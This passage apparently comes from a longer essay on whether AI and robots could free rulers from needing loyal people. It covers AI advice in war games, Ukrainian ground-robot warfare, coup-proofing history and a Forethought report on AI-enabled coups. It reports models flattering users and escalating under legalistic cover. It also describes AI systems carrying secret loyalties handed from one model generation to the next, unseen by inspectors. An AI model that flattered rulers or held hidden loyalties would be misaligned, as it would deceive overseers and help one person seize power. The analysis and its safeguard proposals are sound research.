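Other studies show that a model's advice can be inconsistent, a problem that may persist in later generations of models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or running it again, changed what a model decided. Some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the researchers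 framed the scenario around coercion. One model, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, because it justified its threats in legal language. That language would also make the advice seem respectable to a ruler, and so reassure them.

Inconsistent forecasts do little harm because a user can average them, but a ruler can't average conflicting recommendations about whether to attack. If he dislikes the first recommendation, he can also keep asking until he gets one that suits him.

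### Flattery and false reports

A ruler may easily get an AI adviser to agree with him. AI models tend to agree with their users, a fault researchers call sycophancy and trace partly to training on human ratings, since people rate agreement highly. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering answers higher and trusted the flattering model more.

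Newer models may flatter less, and a careful user can hide his own opinion when he asks. A ruler could hide his too, but his opinions are usually public, and he can have his own system trained to please him. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering model although they had no power over it, and there is little reason to expect more self-discipline from a ruler whose ministers already agree with him.

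Even an honest model would depend on information from people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information had crippled the dictatorships of the twentieth century, but that AI would make it a great advantage for dictators. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disputed this claim in *Spirals of Delusion*. They point out that democracies learn of their mistakes from elections, protests and a free press. An autocrat who has suppressed these may turn to machine learning instead. But his officials falsify the data, his citizens hide their views, and his own beliefs determine what the system looks for, so the results confirm what he already thought. When he acts on them, the consequences produce new data with the same distortions.

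Their example of falsified data is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but the authorities in Wuhan didn't use it. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over, so a better model in Beijing would have had the same false data to analyse.

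The essay came out just before language models became widely used, and these models weaken part of its argument because they draw on writing from all over the world. The essay attributes Putin's decision to invade Ukraine to misjudging both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. Published polls showed that many Ukrainians intended to resist, and a model trained on the open internet could have given him that information. The state of his army would have been harder to assess, because much of the evidence came from officers who had reasons to hide theft and poor training. A system could check some of their reports against fuel deliveries or satellite pictures, if he was willing to allow it.

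A ruler may not be willing to take good advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model of how dictators lose touch with reality. Repression makes the ruler safer for the moment but makes losing power worse for him, so he chooses advisers more for loyalty and less for competence. Less competent advisers then make bad decisions more likely. A capable machine could ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but no adviser, human or machine, can stop a ruler who has made up his mind.

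### Relying on one adviser

Harari has since come to think that AI could endanger the dictator as well. In *Nexus* (2024) he imagines a security system that wakes a ruler in the night to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks permission to strike first. The ruler can't check the claim. If he always trusts the system, it decides which ministers survive. Harari compares him to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and received his news through Sejanus, the commander of his guard.

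Even if an AI adviser has no ambitions of its own, the engineers who filter the ruler's information could steer him. So could an aide who types the questions, given how much the wording of a scenario changed the models' decisions in war games. A ruler can protect himself by consulting systems from several companies and keeping human advisers who dislike one another. But models that have learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, and when the models disagree he has to rely on his own judgement.

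Defenders of machine advice can reply that Sejanus had human ambitions. Human advisers shade their reports to protect their careers or ruin rivals, but a machine has no career or faction, and no hope of succeeding the ruler. A ruler could also ask a machine in private whether his war was lost, without any general learning that he had doubts. Even Bismarck got his way with Kaiser Wilhelm I by threatening to resign, which a virtual Bismarck wouldn't do.

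A ruler has good reason to consult a machine that has no designs on him, but only if the people who build and supply it have none either. Whether they could build one that is loyal to him alone is a separate problem. A minister's career also gives him a reason to want the ruler to survive. An intelligence chief who expects to be shot after a coup will work hard to prevent one.

If a ruler's whole inner circle deserted him, AI could still summarise reports and draft plans, but it could not replace the support he had lost. On 7 August 1974, three senior Republicans from Congress told President Nixon at the White House that fewer than 20 of the 100 senators would stand by him in an impeachment trial. He announced his resignation the next evening. Any competent aide could have counted the votes, and a forecasting system could do it now, but the visit also showed Nixon that the leaders of his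 own party were not offering to help him.

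## Soldiers: Ukraine's robot assaults and the people behind them

A ruler whose own party has abandoned him can still try to stay in power by force if soldiers obey him. Soldiers can refuse by firing over people's heads, staying in barracks, deserting or changing sides. If machines fought in their place, soldiers would have no orders to refuse. Ukraine has probably used robots in ground combat more than any other country. It did so because Russia has far more soldiers and Ukraine wants to keep its own alive, not because its soldiers were disobeying.

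### The attack near Lyptsi

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any soldiers onto the field. Its spokesperson announced the attack on 20 December but did not say when it took place, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024). The fullest accounts are The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) and the state-backed UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*. Both rely on the brigade's soldiers, who were proud of the result and kept some details secret.

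The brigade's commander asked whether several units could organise such an attack within a week. Five to seven people began planning. They mapped exact routes from high-resolution images, because a crater or trench can stop a ground robot and one rainstorm can change the terrain. On a training ground they measured how fast the robots crossed different kinds of terrain and rehearsed the attack three times. Their main worry was that the Russians would spot the robots early and set off the explosives on board. Two days before the attack, soldiers moved the machines to their starting points.

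One officer counted about 30 drones, and another said several dozen. They included:

- ground robots loaded with explosives, which blow themselves up at the target;
- a ground robot with a machine-gun turret;
- first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an on-board camera, one of them armed with an assault rifle;
- large copters that drop munitions;
- reconnaissance drones, which supplied the video that all the pilots watched.

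Aerial drones and ground robots attacked at the same time. The robot with the turret reached its position and fired, and a robot carrying explosives drove into the Russian defences in dense forest. Its explosion destroyed fortifications and cleared enough trees for the drones to see the whole position. The Russians fired mortars and small arms at the robots and sent FPV drones after them. The brigade says the Russians destroyed none, though one robot got stuck in mud and the turret bogged down on its way back. The attack took an hour or two.

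In the soldiers' account, the machines broke the defence, then infantry moved in and secured the position, which Ukraine still held in February 2025. Some retellings leave out the infantry. An essay in the American magazine Palladium, for example, describes the machines overrunning the position and setting up a defensive perimeter around it without a single Ukrainian present.

Fewer than 100 soldiers took part in the drone attack, counting pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff. Every drone had its own pilot, so there were about 30 pilots and up to 70 other people, or roughly three people per drone. The whole group was about the size of an infantry company, so the attack saved lives by moving people out of range but did not save labour.

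The count leaves out the infantry who followed and the people who built the robots, all of them in Ukraine. The brigade's robot platoon also had technicians who wrote firmware for radio modules, soldered damaged parts and rebuilt frames, and it sought recruits who knew radio physics, programming and microcontrollers. An army can train a rifleman in a few months, but training a radio engineer takes longer. If the hundred people behind the Lyptsi attack had refused to take part, their commander would have found them harder to replace than a hundred riflemen.

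### Ground robots by late 2026

Ukraine's forces carried out just over 2,900 missions with ground robots in November 2025, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026). The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) gives 7,511 for January 2026 and 25,143 for August. The October total was 31,398, about 1,000 a day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units have a reason to log every trip because they earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment. But the growth is too large for better record-keeping alone to explain. Between January and May, the number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

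The vast majority of these missions deliver supplies. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces, said in July that only "a very small number" were in combat roles, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. Carrying supplies is dangerous work that soldiers would otherwise do. In the Third Assault Brigade, robots handle 70% of front-line logistics, according to a colonel cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Robots are therefore replacing soldiers on a large scale, but the soldiers who carried supplies were not the ones a ruler would have needed to shoot at a crowd.

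Robots have also taken and held positions. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot unit in the same brigade, said that in the summer of 2025 ground robots and drones captured a Russian position without infantry or a single shot, and that two Russians surrendered to the machines (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, 2026). He called it the first such operation in history, a claim the reporters found hard to corroborate. The prisoners followed orders from a pilot several miles away.

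Late in 2025, one robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days. Soldiers maintained and reloaded it every 48 hours, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). The Small Wars Journal estimates that the robot cost between $10,000 and $30,000. It replaced the soldiers who would otherwise have held that position, but it still depended on people to keep it loaded and charged.

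Robots played a larger part in Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near Lyman, in the east, that ended in October 2026. Operators used robots to fire grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove the robots into the fortifications and detonated them. Heavy drones flew other robots behind Russian lines. The corps in charge says it regained 277 square kilometres, but that figure covers all the forces in the operation. Russian channels later claimed to have repelled an attack by 28 robots in the same area, most of them with grenade launchers. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no Ukrainian confirmation. It adds that a robot's operator sees the ground from a low camera and relies on a reconnaissance drone for the wider view, so fielding one fighting robot may take two machines and two people.

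Zinkevych aimed to replace a third of the infantry with robots in 2026. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the corps, has said that units using ground robots heavily could need up to 30% fewer infantry by the end of the year and eventually up to 80% fewer. Both figures are officers' targets for their own programmes. Another Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

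### Jamming, cables and autonomy

Most of these machines need a constant radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam radio signals. Some drones avoid jamming by using a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them as they fly, though the cable limits their range and movement. Russia's growing use of these drones has extended the area near the front where vehicles can't safely move. This is a large part of why Ukraine now delivers so many supplies by robot.

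The other answer is to let software fly the last part of the attack, known as terminal guidance. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows the target's image and steers into it even if the link fails. Companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt supply Ukraine with a drone, the Bumblebee, that can complete an attack this way, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures come largely from the drones' makers and users.

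Ground robots are becoming more autonomous too. In November 2026 soldiers from the corps that grew out of the Khartiia Brigade said that a robot had driven nearly 20 km along a set route without an operator steering it, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). They had first scanned the route with a laser sensor to build a 3D model. Operators still watched for mines and enemy drones.

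Whether any weapon is already fully autonomous depends on the definition. Transformer said in March 2026 that none was, because a person was still involved somewhere between finding a target and striking it. Palladium says both Russia and Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones that killed people. Either way, the common systems still need a person to pick the target.

Fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance both counter jamming, but they differ in how late a pilot can refuse to strike. With a cable, he can turn the drone away until the last moment, after he has seen who is there. With terminal guidance, his last chance may come when he selects the target.

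Autonomy also lets a small crew run more machines. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including those who maintained the aircraft and studied its video. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three Ukrainian soldiers using software from a company called Swarmer could run a group of three drones, a job that would otherwise have taken nine people. Their unit had used the software with as many as eight drones. Unlike the Air Force figure, the Swarmer figure covers only the crew. Even so, the best recent figures are roughly three people per machine at Lyptsi and about one with Swarmer, and staffing is moving toward the second.

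Small crews can already defeat much larger forces. At Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy put two battalions out of action in a day, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. However, the battalions had made little effort to hide, and the Ukrainians only had to find and hit them, not govern the area afterwards.

### A trench and a city

A ruler who faces an uprising needs to control streets where most people are unarmed. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 suggests at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents, or 10,000 for a city of 500,000. Historians have disputed this rule of thumb, but it shows how different the job is from an attack that took fewer than 100 people and an hour or two.

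Everyone in the position near Lyptsi was a Russian soldier, so the pilots didn't need to tell fighters from civilians. South Korea had the same advantage when it tested sentry guns on its border with the North in 2010. The guns could detect and track a person by themselves, although a soldier was supposed to authorise fire, and they could treat anyone as an intruder because nobody was allowed to be there. In a city, almost everybody has a right to be on the street, so a machine would have to tell fighters from civilians, which AI models cannot yet do reliably. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that models picking targets in drone and satellite images often chose civilians.

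Clearing buildings is harder still for robots. In January 2026 the Third Assault Brigade released a video in which a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines attacked Russian soldiers sheltering in a building. But destroying a building doesn't require searching it room by room or bringing people out alive, and the Lowy Institute's article lists clearing urban buildings among the tasks for which Ukraine still needs soldiers. Police also send robots into buildings, but officers steer them and make the arrests.

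Then the force has to stay for months. The robot with the machine gun stayed for 45 days, but it only had to shoot at anyone who approached. Soldiers in an occupied city also check papers, settle quarrels, guard food deliveries and learn who lives where.

Holding a fixed position is therefore the only one of these jobs that a ground robot has convincingly done, and a person controlled that robot. No government or company has publicly shown an autonomous system that can tell civilians from opponents in a crowd, search an occupied building or keep order in a district for weeks.

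The surrender in 2025 suggests a harsher way to do it. The two Russians walked into captivity by themselves because they believed the pilots would kill them otherwise. A ruler could order civilians about in the same way if they believed his drones would fire. The blog post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would balk at, so governments could ignore mass protests. One critic in the comments replies that controlling a hostile population has always taken large numbers of riflemen and police, as well as some legitimacy. The critic adds that no number of robots could protect even a mine unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. In the post's defence, a ruler who lives off automated mines and factories may care little whether the people around them cooperate.

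They disagree mainly about how much killing a ruler would accept. A ruler who needs the city's taxes and workers loses by destroying it. Machines would therefore be most useful to rulers who need the fewest people for anything else.

### What happens when soldiers refuse

The best-known evidence on security forces that change sides comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

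They recorded defection only where the forces' obedience broke down on a large scale, so a few deserters did not count. According to their analysis, nonviolent campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed when such defections occurred. That figure makes sense as a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a campaign has a one-in-three chance of success without defections, which is odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying that by 46 gives odds of 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96%.

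Even that probably overstates the effect. Soldiers often change sides because they can see that the ruler is about to fall, so the coming victory causes the defection as much as the other way round, and researchers can't run an experiment to separate the two. Nonviolent campaigns have also done worse recently. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of those in the previous decade had succeeded. Still, defection probably does help campaigns succeed, since a ruler whose soldiers won't shoot has lost his last means of clearing the streets. East Germany's government fell after its forces held back in Leipzig in 1989, while Iran's survived after its forces fired on protesters in January 2026.

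Chenoweth often tells the story of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to fire on the crowd in Belgrade in 2000 because he thought his children might be in it. Large movements contain soldiers' relatives and neighbours, and protesters can talk to soldiers who stand in front of them, but not to a drone pilot in a bunker miles away. The pilot can still see the crowd on his screen, and if he lives in the same city he may worry about who is in it.

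### Amodei's "fingers on the button"

Amodei's worry about a drone army run by a handful of people, mentioned earlier with his "virtual Bismarck", rests on the same observation as the civil-resistance research. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, he writes, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army* reports a later version, in which he contrasts soldiers, who can question an unlawful command, with 10 million drones that carry out whatever one leader wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar case and adds that someone could take over an automated army by hacking it or hiding instructions in its software.

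All of them are writing about the future. In February 2026 Amodei said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*. But his argument requires only that one person can control many machines. An invented example shows the consequences.

Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and can hold his capital as long as 6,000 of them do their duty. He loses it if 4,001 refuse. Now suppose he instead has 200 operators running 10,000 armed robots, each as useful as a soldier. He still needs 6,000 robots working. If a loyal operator can take over the robots of a colleague who refuses, the number of refusals that defeats him depends on how many robots one operator can handle.

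| Force | People needed to keep 6,000 at work | Refusals that defeat the ruler | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 soldiers | 6,000 | 4,001 | 40% |
| 200 operators, up to 50 robots each | 120 | 81 | 41% |
| 200 operators, up to 100 robots each | 60 | 141 | 71% |
| 200 operators, up to 1,000 robots each | 6 | 195 | 98% |

The first two rows show that having few operators does not by itself make the ruler safe. If every operator is already busy, about the same share of them has to refuse for the ruler to lose as among the soldiers, and 81 people who work together may find it easier to agree than 4,001 scattered over a city. Each operator who refuses also leaves 50 robots without an operator. In the last two rows, the loyal operators have spare capacity and can cover for the others. If each person had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, the ruler would almost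 certainly lose in the first two cases and almost certainly survive in the last two.

People don't decide independently, and a ruler who needs only 200 operators can screen each one closely and pay them well. With $100 million a year, he could pay each soldier $10,000 or each operator $500,000. The soldiers, especially conscripts, will hold roughly the same opinions as the rest of their country, but the operators may not.

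But besides refusing an order, an operator with 1,000 robots, a tenth of the army, could turn them on the palace before the other operators had time to send theirs against him. Requiring two operators to approve each use of force would reduce this danger, but it would also give each of them a veto. Rulers with small bodyguards have long had this problem, because a ruler who depends on fewer people has more to fear from each of them.

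Today's ratios of people to machines are also far from the example's. At about three people per machine, as at Lyptsi, 10,000 robots would need some 33,000 people, more than three times as many as the soldiers they replaced. At Swarmer's ratio they would need 10,000 operators, as many as the soldiers they replaced. Amodei's argument depends on each person running dozens of machines for weeks in a city, with little help from anyone else.

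Servicing may limit a robot army before software does. If the 10,000 robots needed attention every two days, like the one that held its position for 45 days, crews would have to service 5,000 a day. Even if each technician serviced ten a day, which would be a good rate, the ruler would need about 500 technicians, more than twice the number of operators. If the technicians refused to work, the robots would keep running for up to two days, which is long enough to clear a square but not to hold a city.

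## Small loyal forces, and whether machines could serve as one

Rulers who distrust their armies have long kept a smaller force that they trust more. This force has to hold the palace and a few other places in the capital while everybody else decides which side to take, but it doesn't have to defeat the army or patrol the whole country. If machines could do that job, a ruler might be safe from his own generals long before robots could keep order in a city.

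The wider practice is known as coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces so that no group within them can overthrow the ruler.

### Rival forces in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

The standard study is *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan. It counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had 15 successful coups by 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there that year and ruled until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979 and lasted until the American invasion of 2003, despite losing a war over Kuwait in 1991.

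These two rulers and the Saudi royal family used much the same methods. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and to members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army that answered to them through a separate chain of command, and several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also trained their regular officers well, which can deter coups because a skilled officer can see how many units a coup would need, and the more people he has to recruit, the likelier it is that one of them will report him. All this was expensive. Saudi Arabia and Iraq paid for it mostly with oil money, while Syria relied more on aid from other Arab states and on letting security officials profit from smuggling.

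A ruler never has enough relatives to police a country. Quinlivan calculated how many security men a trusted group could supply for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force can take 20, as it did in Northern Ireland and as the US Army's manual suggests. Asad's sect, the Alawites, made up 12% of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000. About 11.4% of Syrians were men aged 20 to 39, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined, there would have been 13.7 security men per 1,000 people. The table extends the calculation to two ruling families, using Quinlivan's population figures.

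| Trusted group | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 inhabitants | Officers whose work each man must do to reach 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.29 | 69 |
| Al-Bu Nasir, Saddam Hussein's tribe | 0.1% | 0.14 | 144 |

The last column roughly shows how much machines would have to add. If each man in Saddam's tribe could direct machines that did the work of 144 officers, the tribe could police Iraq without recruiting anyone else. The robot attack near Lyptsi needed about three people per machine, so nobody is close to this.

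A loyal core near the palace needs far fewer people. It must be large enough to fight any disloyal troops nearby, well enough armed that the army takes it seriously, and close enough to arrive first. The Saudis stationed their National Guard between the capital and the regular army. They recruited it from tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder during a 1929 revolt.

Such a core was tested in Iraq in March 1991, when defeated soldiers near Basra rose against Saddam. The revolt reached Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in about six days, but Baghdad itself stayed quiet. Two Republican Guard brigades, possibly four, were in or near the city, along with a mechanised division that was still forming, which was a small force for a city of about four million. But the ordinary police also stayed at their posts, the government kept supplying food, and many residents owed their jobs to the ruling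 party. Most residents stood aside, so the guard did not have to fight the whole city.

Syria's second army, the Defense Companies, became a threat to Asad himself. He had put his brother Rifaat in command of it, and it had grown to four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Asad survived because he had other loyal forces to call on. He brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division, and for over a month in early 1984 the rival units faced each other in and around the capital. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother and later went into exile.

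### Effects on coups and on war

Quinlivan chose three governments that had survived, so his cases can't show how often coup-proofing fails. Political scientist Erica De Bruin gathered data on security forces in many countries and studied 16 coup attempts closely. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) examines counterbalancing, which means setting other armed forces against the regular army. Coup attempts against rulers who did this were less likely to succeed but no less common. Attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

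The new force may not cause the rise in risk, because a ruler who already fears a coup is more likely to create such a force. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, she admits that her data can't separate the two explanations. The risk rose after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but she found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. She told Hamilton College that a new force can provoke coups by angering the army, and that rival forces make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

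In her account, counterbalancing works mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to fight back. Members of a presidential guard can expect a new government to disband them, or worse, so they resist even when the plotters look strong. The guard also protects the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, looked at coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made capture less likely.

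Other researchers are more sceptical. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that although sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers time, the general risk of a coup stays high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best protection depends on who is plotting, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities. A machine guard might stop a colonel with a few tanks but do little about a defence minister who has the authority to give it orders.

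Coup-proofing also weakens armies. Shortly before their joint attack on Israel in October 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria kept its tanks with the Republican Guards and two armoured divisions behind the front, so the divisions that opened the attack had older equipment. Two battalions of the Republican Guards went into battle alone on the third day and seem to have lost many of their T-62s.

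A ruler's fear of a coup can also help rebels. Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that coup-proofed governments often have good troops but hesitate to send them away from the capital. Machines would ease this problem only if the ruler had enough of them to fight the rebels and guard the palace at once.

### Foreign guards

A ruler without enough trusted relatives can hire foreigners who have no family in the country. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The government largely keeps Shia citizens out of the army and police, and recruits Sunnis from abroad, many of them Pakistanis. It hired more after mass protests began in February 2011. In July, Al Jazeera reported that at least 2,500 former Pakistani servicemen had joined, enlarging the riot police and national guard by about half. About 1,000 Saudi soldiers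 and 500 Emirati police had also entered the country in March.

The monarchy survived, but it is hard to say how much the recruits contributed, since Bahrain's own army stayed loyal and neighbouring states supported the king. The government gave citizenship to many of the foreign recruits, and the opposition accused it of trying to change the balance between the sects.

In the same year, Abu Dhabi's crown prince was paying for a battalion of foreigners. The *New York Times* reported in May 2011 that Erik Prince, founder of the American security company Blackwater, was forming an 800-man force, including Colombians and South Africans, under a contract worth $529 million, or about $660,000 a man. The force's possible tasks included putting down internal revolts. According to the newspaper, Erik Prince did not want Muslims in it because he thought they might not kill other Muslims. No uprising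 followed in the Emirates, so the battalion's willingness to kill Muslims was never tested there.

Foreign guards depend on the ruler for their pay and their right to stay, and they are unlikely to have relatives in the crowd. Iran's government got this last advantage from foreign militias in January 2026. But foreign guards can go home, so they have less reason to die for a ruler who seems about to fall. Robots have no relatives in the crowd and no home to return to, but a ruler who uses them depends on the engineers who supply and maintain them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards of the Roman emperors.

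### Guards who sold an empire, and guards who would not attack

In March 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it, and offered the throne to whoever would pay most. Cassius Dio, a historian who was then a senator in Rome, describes two men bidding against each other. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, but he ruled for only 66 days. The guard abandoned him when Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the legions of the Danube frontier, and Severus replaced the guardsmen with his own soldiers. The guard could choose an emperor while the legions were far away, but it couldn't keep him in power once they arrived.

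A loyal core can also decline to act, as Alpha, the KGB's elite counterterrorist unit, did in August 1991. On 19 August, a group of Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms announced that they had taken power, while holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside. The plotters planned to send in Alpha, which could almost certainly have taken the building.

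Alpha didn't attack. Its officers had looked at the crowd and expected a massacre. They also remembered January 1991, when the unit had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania. Fourteen civilians and one of Alpha's own men died, and the leaders in Moscow then denied having ordered the assault. After the coup failed, the officers had good reason to stress their refusal, and accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order. But the unit hesitated again in October 1993, when Yeltsin wanted it to storm the same building, now held by his opponents. It eventually went in and negotiated their surrender.

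The men of Alpha were well paid, carefully selected and used to killing, but they still asked who would take the blame. A machine that obeyed whoever held the right authority would not have asked, which is the best reason to think machines might change the outcome of such a night.

### Coups as contests over expectations

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a few troops can decide a coup because most officers care less about who wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a battle with fellow soldiers. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do. In Singh's account, a coup succeeds when its leaders convince the rest of the military that it has already succeeded, even if they control very little. The book draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants, and includes long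 studies of Ghana's coups and the Soviet one.

A small difference in officers' expectations can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose an officer loses his post if he stays with a ruler who falls, and suffers a punishment three times as bad if he joins a coup that fails. If he puts the coup's chances at *p*, his expected loss is *p* for staying and 3(1 − *p*) for joining, so he does better to join only if *p* is above 75%. If every officer thinks the chance is 80%, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if they all think it is 70%, they all stay and it fails, even though each side can have the same number of tanks in both cases.

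Singh found that coups by the most senior officers succeed most often, because these officers can use their authority and ordinary meetings to make success look certain. The Soviet plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they wasted this advantage. The acting president's hands shook at their televised press conference, and the evening news showed Yeltsin standing on a tank, so soldiers watching at home could see that the outcome was uncertain.

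Machines could matter in a coup even if there were far too few of them to win a battle. Robots would not waver when other units did, and if they held the palace whatever the generals said, they could persuade officers that the coup would fail. But officers would have to believe that the robots worked and that nobody else could take control of them. Every officer knows a human guard's record, whereas an untested robot guard might persuade no one.

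### Forethought's argument about AI-enabled coups

The fullest argument that machines could serve as a loyal core is in an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet, but in 2025 they thought it plausible within five or ten years.

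Davidson and his co-authors start, as Sharp did, from the fact that even a dictator needs people. Soldiers' reluctance to obey unlawful orders has been one of the main barriers to coups, and in stable democracies soldiers also expect their comrades to refuse. An AI workforce could have *singular loyalty*, obeying one person or a small group, which would leave nobody to refuse. They don't think this would happen by default, because many people would insist that military AI follow the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand that the machines obey him. They imagine a system trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, and deployed in a hurry because of a war scare.

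Democracies might notice and forbid a robot army that openly obeys the president. The report next describes the danger of *secret loyalty*, in which a system appears to serve an institution but actually serves somebody else. Human plotters have to recruit others, any of whom may talk. If AI systems mostly built their own successors, the head of an AI company could have a hidden loyalty added without telling any employee, and each generation could pass it on to the next. Military inspectors might not find it, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs. According to the report, though, this would be very hard to do unnoticed today, and detection methods will also improve.

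*Exclusive access* removes the restraint that many companies, agencies and parties can place on one another when they have similar tools. Rising costs, or a government decision to merge AI projects, could leave one organisation far ahead, with only a few executives or officials allowed to use its best systems. Those few could get political and military advice nobody else had, and develop weapons without a staff who might alert the press. They could also make other systems loyal to them.

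Plotters would not need to replace every soldier. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, as Singh's theory predicts. The report argues that after a coup, AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

That last step requires more capable technology than the coup does. A few thousand armed machines might hold a capital for a night, but running a country whose officials, engineers and workers stayed at home would require machines that could do nearly all their jobs. If these were not ready, the new ruler would be in the position of Julianus, who had bought the guard's support but still needed the empire's.

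### Proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes safeguards meant to restore the lost checks. It says AI developers should write rules that stop their systems from helping with coups, have independent groups test whether the systems follow them, and audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Security measures should constrain senior executives as well as outsiders, and several independent organisations should have access to the most capable systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, forbid government AI from serving a political party, and make sure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

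Buying from several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing, but De Bruin's research suggests that human counterweights resist coups because their members expect to lose their jobs or lives if the plotters win. A robot has nothing to lose, so it will resist only if its designers have specified when it should, or if the officers in charge of it have something to lose.

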